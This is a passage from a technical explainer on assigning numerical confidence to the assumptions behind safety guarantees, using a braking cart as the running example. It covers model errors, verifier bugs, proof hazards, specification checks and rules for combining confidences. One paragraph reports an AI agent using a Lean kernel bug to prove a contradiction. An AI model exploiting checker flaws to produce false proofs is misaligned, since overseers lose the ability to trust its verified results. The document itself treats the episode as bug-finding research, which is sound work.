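For the quadrotor and the car, a filter with a large fixed margin prevented collisions as well as the filter with the changing uncertainty built in, but it was more intrusive. In the car test, it acted in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the other filter. The filter with the changing uncertainty built in had a clearer safety advantage in the pursuit test, where jumps in the estimate gradually used up the fixed margins, but it intervened in 91 to 100% of runs.

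Paudel and Borquez report a 95% interval of 0 to 0.19% for the collision rate, based on zero collisions in 2,000 runs. The interval accounts for sampling error within the simulator, but not for the chance that the theorem's premise about the estimator's errors is false. In the pursuit test, for instance, the simulated noise had exactly the strength that the estimator assumed, but a real sensor with a loose mounting might behave quite differently.

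The theorem also covers only one instant at a time. The collision rate of 2.5% in the hardest pursuit case doesn't contradict the 1.1% that the theorem allows per instant, because a run contains many instants. Paudel and Borquez leave a guarantee for the whole trajectory to future work, but the sum over steps gives a rough idea of the margin it would need. To keep the total below 1% over 6,000 steps, each step may contribute 1 in 600,000, which requires κ = 5.16. With a standard deviation of 15 cm, the margin would grow from 45 cm to 77 cm. The bell curve would also have to be accurate more than five standard deviations from the mean, where hardly anyone has enough data to check it.

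Lasting errors need a separate check, because the reported uncertainty may not reflect them. If the cart has a new tyre 3% larger than its software assumes, the software will read a true speed of 10.3 m/s as 10 m/s on every step of every mission. Comparing the speed estimate with an outside instrument would reveal the error. If the engineers also used the wheel sensor to measure pushes, the same fault would make the disturbance bound unreliable.

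### What the model leaves out

The tests so far assume that the model has the right variables. The cart's model has two, distance and speed. Suppose brake temperature also matters, because the brake fades partway through a stop if it starts hot but not if it starts cold. If the cart rested before each of its 150 missions, every stop began with a cold brake, and a model with fading predicts the same records as a model without it. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other, so another 15,000 cold stops would not change the assessor's doubt about fading.

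The learned bound gets narrower with every batch of data. But a Gaussian process over distance and speed doesn't include temperature, so it treats a hot stop at a familiar speed as well covered by the data. Learning the whole model from data does not avoid this problem. Oh and colleagues need no equations of motion, but they still assume that the state and the control together determine how the system moves, and somebody has to choose the state variables. As a partial remedy for conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input so that older measurements count for less.

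A test in the right condition is far more informative. Suppose the assessor gives a 5% probability that the brake fades, and ten stops in quick succession would expose the fading 90% of the time. If none appears, the doubt falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

The engineers have to think of heat before they can run this test. To get some idea of how well the model predicts stops under conditions that nobody thought of, they can hold out whole conditions. For example, they can fit the model without any heavy-load data and check whether the heavy-load stops fall within the predicted bounds, then do the same for wet floors and steep ones. Holding out individual stops at random is a much weaker test, because data from every condition then remain in the fit.

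In an experiment by Seo and Bajcsy, success under the original conditions was poor evidence of success under others. They took 100 successful runs in which a person had steered a simulated robot arm to slide one block on to another, and replayed the same actions with 20 different settings of the block's mass, friction and bounciness. Only 10 of the 100 runs avoided failure in all 20 settings. A filter based on the world model's average predictions raised the number to 11, and one based on the calibrated worst case raised it to 77.

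Residuals can reveal a missing variable if it varied during the tests. When the model is complete, they should show no pattern against anything the engineers recorded, such as the load, the time of day or the number of stops in the last ten minutes. Long stretches of residuals with the same sign suggest that the model is missing a variable that changes slowly. Two clusters of residuals at the same distance and speed suggest a hidden condition that switches between two values. A plot without a pattern rules out only the variable on its axis, and only over the range tested.

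Hardware trials include influences that the simulator's designer left out, but they also need variety. Seo and Bajcsy ran the egg-serving robot with a bare spatula and with each of two kinds of tape on it, to imitate different amounts of oil. The filter based on average predictions prevented failures on only some surfaces, so a trial on one surface could easily have made it look adequate.

A designer who suspects a missing variable can sometimes cover it with a wider disturbance bound. Lin and colleagues do this when they model a walking robot as a simple car, and they note that a large enough bound can contain any modelling error but makes the system more cautious. If a hot brake loses up to 0.6 m/s², the cart's designer can set D = 1.6 and start braking at 16.2 m. The designer then counts the doubt about fading under the disturbance bound instead of the model class. Seo and Bajcsy found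 that the approach can work even when the physics is fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the network's errors and details the cameras cannot show, such as a small difference in a block's angle. With one of the controllers they tested, failures fell from 56% without a filter to 39% with a filter that used average predictions and 18% with one that used the calibrated worst case. But the network had learned from about 3,000 runs in which those hidden details varied, and the cold-brake data contain no comparable variation.

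### Values for the cart

The table gives the assessor's confidence in each assumption for one mission. Both the evidence and the values are illustrative.

| Assumption | Evidence | Main remaining doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model class | Steady braking in cold, hot, wet and fully loaded stops | A condition that nobody tried | 0.97 |
| Disturbance bound | 150 missions with no push above 1 m/s² | Later missions may differ from those 150 | 0.98 |
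| State estimate | Readings compared with surveyed marks | Rare large errors and lasting faults | 0.99 |

For the disturbance bound, the assessor starts from the 99.3% that the uniform prior gives and subtracts 1.3 percentage points because all 150 missions took place in one dry month. The result, 98%, equals 100% minus the 2% upper limit only by coincidence. For the state estimate, the assessor allows 0.5% for random errors, which requires an error rate of about 1 in 1.2 million per step, and 0.5% for a lasting fault such as the wrong tyre.

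The figure for the model class, 0.97, is the lowest because it can't be calculated from a formula and depends on the assessor's judgement of how likely an untested condition is to matter. If the model class is wrong, it is wrong for every mission, so the figure is the same for 1,000 missions as for one, unlike the other two figures.

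## Estimating confidence in the numerics, the proof and the specification

The cart's stored safety values, the proof behind them and the specification are each either right or wrong, and that does not change from run to run. Unlike strong pushes, they have no failure rate to measure, so the assessor has to consider how a mistake could have been made and how likely the checks were to catch it.

### Errors in a computed value function

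A level-set solver, the standard program for computing a value function on a grid, gives V only at the grid points. The cart doesn't need one, but suppose its designer stores the braking distance in a table with an entry for every 0.5 m/s. Including the 0.1 s delay, the cart needs 12.5 m to stop from 9.5 m/s and 13.0 m from 9.7 m/s. If the software uses the nearest entry, a cart travelling at 9.7 m/s starts braking half a metre too late. If it draws a straight line between the two neighbouring entries, the result is less than 1 cm too long. Braking distance curves upwards with speed, so the straight line never underestimates it. Most value functions curve both ways, so the error from a straight line can be unsafe.

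The solver also makes errors at the grid points themselves, because it estimates the slope of V from differences between neighbouring points. These estimates are poor where V has a kink, such as at states from which swerving left and swerving right are equally good. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that grid solutions become exact only as the spacing approaches zero, and are not guaranteed to err on the safe side before then. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that it is also hard to predict how fine the grid needs to be.

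One common check is to halve the grid spacing and the time step and see how far the answer moves. If it moves by 4 cm and the error is proportional to the step, another 4 cm of error remains. But the Crandall–Lions theorem, which covers a broad class of solvers, guarantees only that the error shrinks with the square root of the time step, and at that rate nearly 10 cm would remain. Measured errors can be much smaller. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) compares the boundary from its own method with the classical one in a two-variable problem. With 300 grid points per side, the two boundaries differed by at most 0.0017, less than the grid spacing.

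Neural value functions are harder to trust. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation and penalizes any error in the equation. It penalizes positive and negative errors alike, but errors of one sign push the learned value above the true one, which can make unsafe states look safe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 200,000 points in each of four systems. For DeepReach and a later variant called MADR, 25 to 52% of the points had an error of the dangerous sign. Their method, ConDR, aims for a value slightly below the true one and reduced the share to between 1 and 3%.

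The table gives their results for one aircraft avoiding a collision with another, using first three variables and then six to describe the pair. Every run started from a state known to be safe, and the second aircraft pursued the first.

| Value function | Points with a dangerous error (3 / 6 variables) | Unsafe states passed as safe | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 17.8% / 14.0% |
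| DeepReach | 25% / 52% | 0.2% / 1.2% | 4.6% / 3.4% |
| MADR | 49% / 50% | 2.7% / 2.0% | 9.0% / 4.8% |
| ConDR | 1% / 3% | 0.09% / 0.06% | 0% / 2.1% |

Most of the dangerous errors were evidently too small to change a state's label. But ConDR still allowed collisions in the six-variable version, even though it mislabelled hardly any unsafe states there. The collisions may have happened because the filter also uses the learned function's slope to choose the evasive turn, and the slope can be wrong even where the label is right.

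Under ConDR's theorem, the exact solution of the shifted equation lies between V − ετ and V, where ε is the margin built into the training and τ is the time left, so it never classifies an unsafe state as safe. A trained network only approximates that solution. Givens and colleagues therefore bound the remaining error by sampling, much as conformal prediction bounds a disturbance, and have 99.9% confidence that the error stays below a certain size on 99% of the sampled region. They acknowledge that this is not a formal certificate, because the theorem needs a bound at every point. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) also offers a probabilistic guarantee, by calibrating when a learned safe controller should take over.

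Solanki and colleagues do prove a bound at every point. They give the network's formula to a solver that searches the whole region for a point where the imbalance exceeds a chosen limit. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network near that point and try again. If it proves that none exists, the true value must lie within ε of the learned one. Their example moves like the cart, with one position and one speed, but has no disturbance. The solver certified ε = 0.30 in 23 minutes and, after retraining, ε = 0.243 in 92 minutes, but the attempt at the next target, 0.2187, failed.

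A bound of 0.243 is loose, since the learned function starts from a value of only −0.5 at the centre of the set. The network had just 16 neurons, and Solanki and colleagues say the solver limits network size in practice. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) tries to make such verification easier by searching more widely for counterexamples during training. For now, an assessor can have a proved error bound for a small problem or a sampled error bound for a large one, and the sampled bound deserves less confidence.

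### Faults in the checking software

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network for every input in some range. To test whether verifiers ever "prove" something false, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks for *SoundnessBench*. Each network classified almost every input near a given example correctly but got one planted input wrong. They kept the 206 planted faults that strong automated attacks could not find. Any verifier that declared one of these cases safe had to contain a bug.

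Three of the four verifiers tested made false claims. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each made up to 10, depending on the settings, and the 2023 version of Marabou made 29. The 2024 version of Marabou and the fourth verifier, PyRAT, made none, but neither could handle every network, and a verifier that runs out of time also makes no false claims. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that treated every averaging window, without warning, as moving by its own width, so their agreement was no evidence that either was right. The field's annual contest has since adopted this kind of test, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark in which every case has a counterexample.

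Even a verifier without bugs usually reasons about exact numbers, while computers round. In ordinary double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses such differences to build networks that detect the precision or order of a calculation and change their behaviour accordingly, so a proof about the network on paper can be false of the network in use. Someone has to build such a network deliberately, and rounding would normally shift the cart's braking point by far less than a millimetre. But rounding is hard to include in a proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that leading network verifiers ignore it, and that even the best of the tools that model it exactly fail on most of the paper's test problems.

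### Software that may be perfect

As the Sizewell B example showed, an assessor can give a probability to the claim that a system has no design faults. For software, Littlewood calls this the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) distinguishes perfection from correctness. Correct software does what its specification requires, while perfect software also has the right specification.

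The probability of failure on a randomly chosen use splits into two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

Perfect software never fails, so the first part is zero, which leaves

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

The earlier estimate for a possibly bad floor (0.05 × 0.01) had the same form. An assessor who doesn't know how often a wrong specification causes a crash can set the second factor to 1. A 5% probability that the specification is wrong then gives a 5% probability of a crash, which is pessimistic for one mission but is an upper limit for any number of missions.

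The formula is useful because testing alone cannot show that a failure rate is very small. Rushby cites an estimate that it could take 114,000 years of tests to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which aviation requires for catastrophic failures. Prior confidence that a system is free of critical faults lets an assessor predict a longer failure-free period from the same tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that a system with n failure-free hours and no other evidence has about an even chance of running another n hours without failure. If the assessor was already 95% confident that it had no critical faults, the same record makes another 10n failure-free hours likely.

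Multiplying the two factors is safe only if the assessor's beliefs about them are independent. Suppose the developers were equally likely to be careful or careless, with both factors at 1% for a careful team and 9% for a careless one. Each factor then averages 5%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25%. The correct figure is 0.41%, the average of the products for each type of team (0.01% and 0.81%). Setting the second factor to 1 avoids this problem too.

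### What can go wrong with a formal proof

To estimate the probability of perfection for software with a formal proof, Rushby lists the ways the proof could mislead. The table applies the list to the cart.

| Hazard | Example for the cart | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are wrong | They protect the wall but not a person standing in front of it | Review the whole safety case |
| The formal statements contradict each other | One puts the braking at 5 m/s² or more, another at 4.5 or less | Describe one cart that satisfies them all |
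| The formal statements are consistent but wrong | Distance runs from the front axle, not the bumper | Derive consequences and try examples |
| The formal work leaves gaps | The proof covers the formula but not the code that reads the table | Test the code on the cart's own computer |
| The proof tool is unsound | The tool accepts a false step | Use a second, independently written checker |

A contradiction among the assumptions is the easiest error to overlook in a finished proof, because any conclusion follows from it. The two braking figures in the table contradict each other, so an engineer could use them to prove that the cart is safe at full speed 1 cm from the wall.

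Rushby says wrong requirements appear to be the main source of failures in safety-critical systems, but leaves them out of the calculation because they would undermine far more than the proof. From experience, Rushby ranks wrong formal statements first among the other hazards, gaps second and unsound tools a distant third. For a target of one in 10,000, Rushby thinks careful checking could justify probabilities of about one in 10,000 for each of the first two and one in 100,000 for the third. These add up to about twice the target, so they can only be order-of-magnitude estimates, and the ranking is more useful than the numbers. In *What Is Assurance?*, a set of slides on the same method, Rushby gives figures ten times larger and then asks why 10⁻³ and not 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴.

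AI systems now write machine-checked proofs too long for anyone to read. People can still trust them because a small program called a kernel checks every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration using the proof language Lean, explains that a kernel bug could let someone prove a contradiction, and from that any statement. Such bugs are rare, and independently written checkers guard against them. In 2009 Rushby knew of no false claim from a major tool that had come into wider use.

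AI has since become good at finding these bugs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that one release of Lean fixed a kernel bug found with the help of an OpenAI model, and that a later release fixed three more that AI testing had exposed. An OpenAI agent had used one of these three to write two proofs of a contradiction. Each fix makes the current kernel more trustworthy but also suggests that people trusted the earlier versions slightly too much.

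A sound kernel cannot show that the model matches the machine, and the theorem may not express what its writer meant. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five popular collections of Lean problems and recorded 4,833 findings. They confirmed 398 of these mechanically, including false statements and theorems that held only because nothing satisfied their premises.

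Some of these traps are specific to the language. *ProofVMM* (2026) warns that Lean gives functions a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. For example, division by zero returns zero. If somebody defined a safe cart in Lean as one with x ≥ v²/(2(a − D)), and the worst push equalled the full braking of 5 m/s², the required distance would be zero. A cart touching the wall at 10 m/s would then count as safe, although no distance would be enough for it to stop. *ProofVMM* also describes a submission with 21 kernel-checked auxiliary theorems, none of which helped prove the main claim.

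### Bugs in systems with a proof

Some evidence about the relative size of these hazards comes from testing systems that had been proved correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes that each kept data consistent across several computers and had a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, although the team searched specifically for protocol bugs. A year of bug reports for four comparable systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs.

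Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server relied on each request arriving in one piece and crashed when one didn't. Another crashed because code generated from the proved part ran out of memory, which the proof did not cover. Three bugs were in the verification tools. One of them made the build program report success whenever the underlying prover crashed, so even a program containing a false assertion would pass.

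The other two were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code in IronFleet that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification omitted this protection and did not consider it part of the property they had promised. Both positions are defensible, so an assessor would have to find out whether users relied on the protection.

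*Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT course notes, mentions a similar gap in a verified file system, whose specification of one operation differed from what some users expected. The later work on tools makes the cores of verification programs look less reliable than the 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues did. That study found tool bugs only in the surrounding scripts and error handling, whereas the bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were in the calculation of bounds and the Lean bugs were in the kernel.

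A base rate drawn from these counts would be nearly meaningless for the cart. All three prototypes had bugs, so the uniform prior used earlier for clean missions gives an 80% probability that the next verified system has one too. But Fonseca and colleagues urge care with such small numbers. Their counts depend on how long they searched, and nobody knows how many bugs they missed. The prototypes also differed widely. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in the connecting layer, while another had eight. And many of the bugs would have no counterpart in a machine that reads one table and applies one brake. The study does help the assessor decide where to look first, which for the cart is the code between the sensor, the table and the brake.

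### Checking a specification

No proof can establish that a specification is the right one, so the assessor has to rely on checks that could expose a mistake. The obvious first check is to have the specification read, preferably by people who know how workers use the cart. A reader who asks what the workers carry may discover the overhanging load, which algebra would not reveal.

But reading a specification can miss many flaws. Rushby recalls that when researchers ran automated analysis on specifications, some of them from industry, most had flaws. He recommends challenging a specification by deriving statements that ought to follow from it and checking that false ones do not. In the cart example, the specification should classify a stationary cart 1 m from the wall as safe, but not a cart whose longest permitted load is already touching the wall. If the specification gets either case wrong,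 someone has to correct it before anyone discusses probabilities.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking the system and checking that verification then fails. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet's code until it found one that disabled the protection against repeated requests and still passed verification. This took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts in three functions, so the method can be slow without guidance. For the cart, an engineer can add 0.4 m to the front of the simulated vehicle. If the simulated load hits the wall and the run still meets the specification for a safe stop, the modelled outline is too short.

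Independent restatement finds a different kind of mistake. A second engineer, who has not seen the formal specification, writes another from the original safety requirement. A program then searches for a situation that one version allows and the other forbids. If the first engineer measured the distance to the wall from the bumper and the second measured it from the end of the load, the program would find a cart whose bumper is 0.2 m from the wall and whose load sticks out 0.4 m. The engineers then have to settle what the requirement means. This comparison will miss any misunderstanding the engineers share, and tests based on the same specification as the proof will repeat the specification's mistakes.

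The assessor can estimate what share of errors these checks catch by planting some. Suppose a colleague puts ten realistic mistakes into copies of the cart's specification and the full set of checks catches seven. The detection rate is then roughly 70%, although ten is a small sample and real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

### Asking experts for a probability

The assessor also needs a probability that the specification was wrong before the checks began, and usually has to ask people for it. In a structured elicitation, the organizer first words the question so that it has a definite answer ("Will any permitted load extend beyond the modelled outline?"). The experts see the same evidence and write down their probabilities and reasons privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. They then discuss the differences and answer again privately, and the organizer combines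 the final answers by a rule fixed in advance. Rushby notes that people find it much easier to state beliefs about one quantity than about several together, so it makes sense to ask about each assumption separately. (An organizer could also put the questions to language models.)

Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people, including experts, are often overconfident. Their 90% ranges commonly contain the true answer much less than 90% of the time. Organizers of expert surveys therefore add test questions with known answers, and some give more weight to the experts who do well on them. If an engineer said "95% sure" about 60 past statements and 51 proved true, the engineer was wrong 15% of the time, so a stated doubt of 5% should be nearer 15%. With only 60 statements, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 27%.

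This correction is harder to make for specifications, because we may never learn whether a specification is correct. One that has caused no trouble for ten years may be correct, or the dangerous load may not have occurred yet. Test questions on related matters, such as how many of last year's specifications had to be fixed, are only a rough substitute.

Averaging can also hide the most useful answer. If three experts put the doubt about the cart's specification at 5%, 10% and 30%, the average is 15%, and two-thirds of it comes from the 30% estimate. Before averaging, the organizer should find out whether the expert who gave that estimate has seen a load that the others haven't.

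### Values for the cart

The assessor's confidence in the numerics is 0.995. A program has compared every stored braking distance with an exact calculation, and linear interpolation between entries never underestimates the distance. The remaining 0.005 consists of 0.004 for faults in the code that reads the table and 0.001 for a mistake in the proof, which is only a few lines of algebra. These figures, like the experts' answers, are illustrative judgements. The assessor would have much less confidence in a neural value function with only a sampled error bound.

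For the specification, the assessor starts from the experts' average doubt of 15%. The checks would have caught an error 70% of the time and found none in the actual specification, so the doubt falls to

(0.15 × 0.3) / (0.15 × 0.3 + 0.85) ≈ 5%,

which gives a confidence of 0.95. If the checks catch only half of real errors, the same calculation gives 0.92. The specification is thus the least certain of the cart's assumptions so far, and a survey of the loads that workers actually carry would probably improve the figure more than any further work on the proof.

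## Combining the separate confidences into one

The cart's theorem applies only if all its assumptions hold, so the assessor has to combine the five confidences (0.97 for the model class, 0.98 for the disturbance bound, 0.99 for the state estimate, 0.995 for the numerics and 0.95 for the specification) into the probability that all five assumptions hold on the next mission. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that tests have settled the starting state, the actuator limits and the timing, and that nothing is missing from the list. In a real assessment, each of these would add some doubt.

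### Calculating the probability that all assumptions hold

The chain rule gives the exact answer:

P(A1 and A2 and … and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × … × P(An given all the others).

For two assumptions, the chain rule multiplies the probability that A1 holds by the probability that A2 holds given that A1 does. Judging the assumptions in a fixed order, as described earlier to avoid double counting, gives these two probabilities.

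If the assumptions are independent, learning that one holds does not change the confidence in another, and the separate confidences can simply be multiplied together:

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.95 ≈ 0.890.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, defended this product even for claims that might depend on each other. They argued that every claim in a sound safety case has to be true, so an assessor who judges one claim already takes the others for granted. This argument holds only for assessors who actually do so. For example, if an engineer lowers the confidence in the disturbance bound because the speed sensor that supplied the measurements might be faulty, the engineer has not taken the state estimate for granted.

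An assessor who knows nothing about how the assumptions depend on each other can still give a range, called the Fréchet bounds. With confidences c1 to cn,

max(0, c1 + … + cn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(c1, …, cn).

If the next mission has 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the model class might be wrong in 30 of them, the disturbance bound in 20, the state estimate in 10, the numerics in 5 and the specification in 50. If no two of these failures coincide, 115 possibilities contain a failure and 885 do not. Overlap reduces the 115, but only to 50, when all the other failures fall within the specification's 50. That leaves 950 possibilities without a failure, so the joint confidence is between 0.885 and 0.95.

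The lower bound is easier to remember as a sum of doubts. Here, the joint doubt is at most 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.115. This follows from a more general rule in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes showed in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the total uncertainty of its premises. The joint probability can be as low as the bound allows. If exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets wins, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but the probability that they all lose is zero. The doubts add up to 1, so the lower bound is also zero, while multiplying the individual probabilities gives 0.37.

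Which rule is exact for the cart depends on what the assessor meant by each doubt. The table uses the 2% doubt about the disturbance bound as an example and applies if the assessor meant the other doubts in the same way.

| What the 2% means | Joint confidence |
|---|---|
| The bound fails, whether or not the model class is right | Between 0.885 and 0.95 |
| The bound fails, given that the model class is right | 0.890 |
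| The model class is right and the bound fails | 0.885 |

### Why the product and the lower bound nearly agree

For two assumptions with doubts d1 and d2, the product is

(1 − d1)(1 − d2) = 1 − d1 − d2 + d1d2.

The product of two confidences exceeds the lower bound only by d1d2, the chance that both assumptions fail, which is tiny when both doubts are small. The cart's five doubts form ten pairs, whose products add up to 0.0047, and the remaining terms are negligible. A table by Bloomfield and Rushby shows how quickly the two rules diverge as the doubts grow. With six claims at 0.99 each, both rules give 0.94. With six claims at 0.90 each, the product is 0.53 and the lower bound is 0.40.

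The choice between the two rules hardly matters for the cart. But the true figure may not be close to either result, because failures that tend to occur together would raise it towards 0.95. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the sum of doubts and the product. That range seems too narrow, since a common cause can put the joint confidence above the product. An assessor who wants a figure that is safe under any correlation should use 0.885.

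The upper bound is useful mainly for showing how much the weakest assumption limits the joint confidence. Even if the engineers removed every doubt about the other four, the joint confidence would be only 0.95, because the cart cannot satisfy all five assumptions more often than it satisfies the specification assumption.

The sum of doubts is too pessimistic where a guarantee has a backup. Suppose the cart measures its speed with both a wheel sensor and a radar, and the filter uses whichever reading is higher. The speed estimate is then dangerously low only if both read too low. The encyclopedia describes a refined rule that divides each premise's doubt by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal breaks the argument. Here that group is the two sensors. If each has a doubt of 2%, each contributes 1%, and the total is 2% instead of 4%. The rule does not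 assume that the sensors fail independently. With that assumption, the total would be only 0.04%.

### Working back from a target

An assessor can also start with a target joint confidence and calculate how much doubt each assumption may have. For a target of 99%, the doubts about the five assumptions can total at most 1%. Split equally, that is 0.2% each, so each assumption needs a confidence of 99.8%. With ten assumptions, each would need 99.9%. Assuming independence lowers the requirement for five assumptions only slightly, to 99.799%, which is the fifth root of 0.99.

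None of the cart's assumptions meets this standard. The numerics come closest, at 99.5%. Under the uniform prior, the disturbance bound would need 498 clean missions, before any allowance for the weather, and there have been 150 so far.

The designer can split the budget unequally, since only the total counts. The specification, where confidence is hard to get, could be allowed 0.5%, and each of the other four assumptions 0.125%. The budget at least shows early whether a target is realistic. If a designer needs 99% confidence that all five assumptions hold but can hope for only 97% in one of them, more work on the other four can't make up the difference, so the designer should change the design or the theorem.

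### Deciding which doubt to reduce

When the lower bound is 100% minus the sum of the doubts, removing one percentage point of doubt from any assumption raises the bound by one point. The assessor should therefore compare how much doubt each piece of work would remove relative to its cost. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Work | Change in doubt | Days | Points removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
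| Survey the loads that workers carry | 5% to 2% | 3 | 1.0 |
| Check the speed reading against an outside instrument | 1% to 0.6% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Have a second engineer rewrite the code that reads the table | 0.5% to 0.2% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Test the brake in more conditions | 3% to 2% | 5 | 0.2 |
| Run more missions in another season | 2% to 1% | 20 | 0.05 |

The model class is the second most doubtful assumption, but more brake tests rank only fourth by doubt removed per day, because they take five days to remove one percentage point. The three most efficient jobs also take five days in total, and they raise the lower bound on the probability that every assumption holds from 0.885 to 0.922. The cart would then meet a 90% target, which it now misses.

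The three percentage points for the load survey are the probability that it finds a real mistake. There is a 5% chance that the modelled outline is too short, and the survey would reveal this 60% of the time. So there is a 3% chance that the designer finds and corrects the mistake, and a 2% chance that it remains.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) recommends numerical confidence for much the same purposes, namely weighing cost against confidence and seeing how confidence is spread across an argument. This use depends little on the absolute figures. Doubling every doubt in the table, both before and after the work, would not change the ranking.

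### Rules for arguments of a different shape

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) withdrew their general recommendation of the product and the sum of doubts in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the technical report that the 2026 paper revises. Both rules give very low values in large safety cases. In their 2022 example, every claim rests on four others, and each item at the bottom has a confidence of 0.99. The product falls to 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, 0.52 after three and less than 0.08 after four. Both rules also ignore the structure of the argument, so the same 256 pieces of evidence give the same result however they are arranged.

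The underlying problem is that claims can support a conclusion in different ways. Two claims might cover different circumstances, or they might be separate reasons to believe the same thing. In logic both cases look the same, because all that matters is whether every claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby now ask how much of the doubt about the conclusion each claim removes, which leads to different formulas for different arguments. They illustrate the formulas with three claims that have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

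| Rule | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | The lowest possible probability that all three hold |
| Product | 0.612 | The probability that all three hold, if they are independent |
| Chain rule | 0.761 | The probability that all three hold, if the second has probability 0.89 given the first and the third 0.95 given both |
| Average | 0.85 | The probability that the claim for the case at hand holds, if each covers a third of the cases |
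| Product of doubts | 0.997 | The probability that at least one holds, if their failures are independent |

The weakest of the three claims has a confidence of 0.8, so the probability that all three hold is at most 0.8. The average of the confidences and one minus the product of the doubts both exceed 0.8, so neither can be used for a theorem that needs every assumption.

Averaging confidences works when each one applies to different circumstances. Suppose 70% of the cart's missions are indoors, where confidence in the disturbance bound is 0.98, and 30% are in a yard, where it is 0.90. For a mission chosen at random, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90, or 0.956, because only one of the two figures applies to any mission. But the cart's guarantee requires all five assumptions, including those about its model class, sensors and specification, to hold at once. Averaging the five confidences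 gives 0.977, which can't be the probability that they all hold because it is higher than the confidence in the specification alone. Adding five assumptions that are certainly true would raise the average to 0.989.

Multiplying the doubts is appropriate when there are separate reasons for believing the same claim. In an example from the 2025 report, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time, which leaves a confidence of 99.5%. For the cart's five assumptions, the same formula gives a doubt of about 1.5 in a billion. That is the probability that all five are false, but one false assumption is enough to void the guarantee.

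Independence also matters much more here than it does when every assumption has to hold. Assuming independence changed the cart's joint doubt only from 11.5% to 11.0%, but it reduces the doubt for the two checks on the program to 0.5%, when the true figure could be as high as 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply the resulting confidence by the confidence that the checks are different enough. If that is 90%, the 99.5% drops to just under 90%, which is less than testing alone seemed to offer. This method is probably too harsh, because it gives the checks no credit if they turn out to be too similar, but it prevents a very high figure from resting on independence that nobody has examined.

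In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) likewise multiply confidences in different claims that must all hold, but pool several pieces of evidence about one claim. Suppose the cart completes another 150 clean missions. Under the uniform prior, each batch alone gives a confidence of 99.3% in the disturbance bound. Multiplying the two would wrongly lower confidence to 98.7%, even though the new evidence supports the bound. Pooling all 300 missions raises it to 301/302, or 99.7%.

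Bloomfield and Rushby still use the chain rule where a conclusion needs every claim and later claims depend on earlier ones. Their example comes from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which examines a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day (48% confidence), revise the safety case within five days of detecting it (81%), and take the system offline within a day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds (56%). The doubts total 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a joint confidence of zero. Multiplying the three confidences gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the later claims already assume the earlier steps succeeded, so this multiplication is the chain rule and the 21.8% is exact, given those inputs.

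Multiplying the confidences treats every claim as indispensable, which is partly why the product is low for a large safety case. This treatment is correct for the cart, whose guarantee needs all five of its assumptions, so the objections to the older rules mostly do not apply to it.

### From confidence to the risk of a collision

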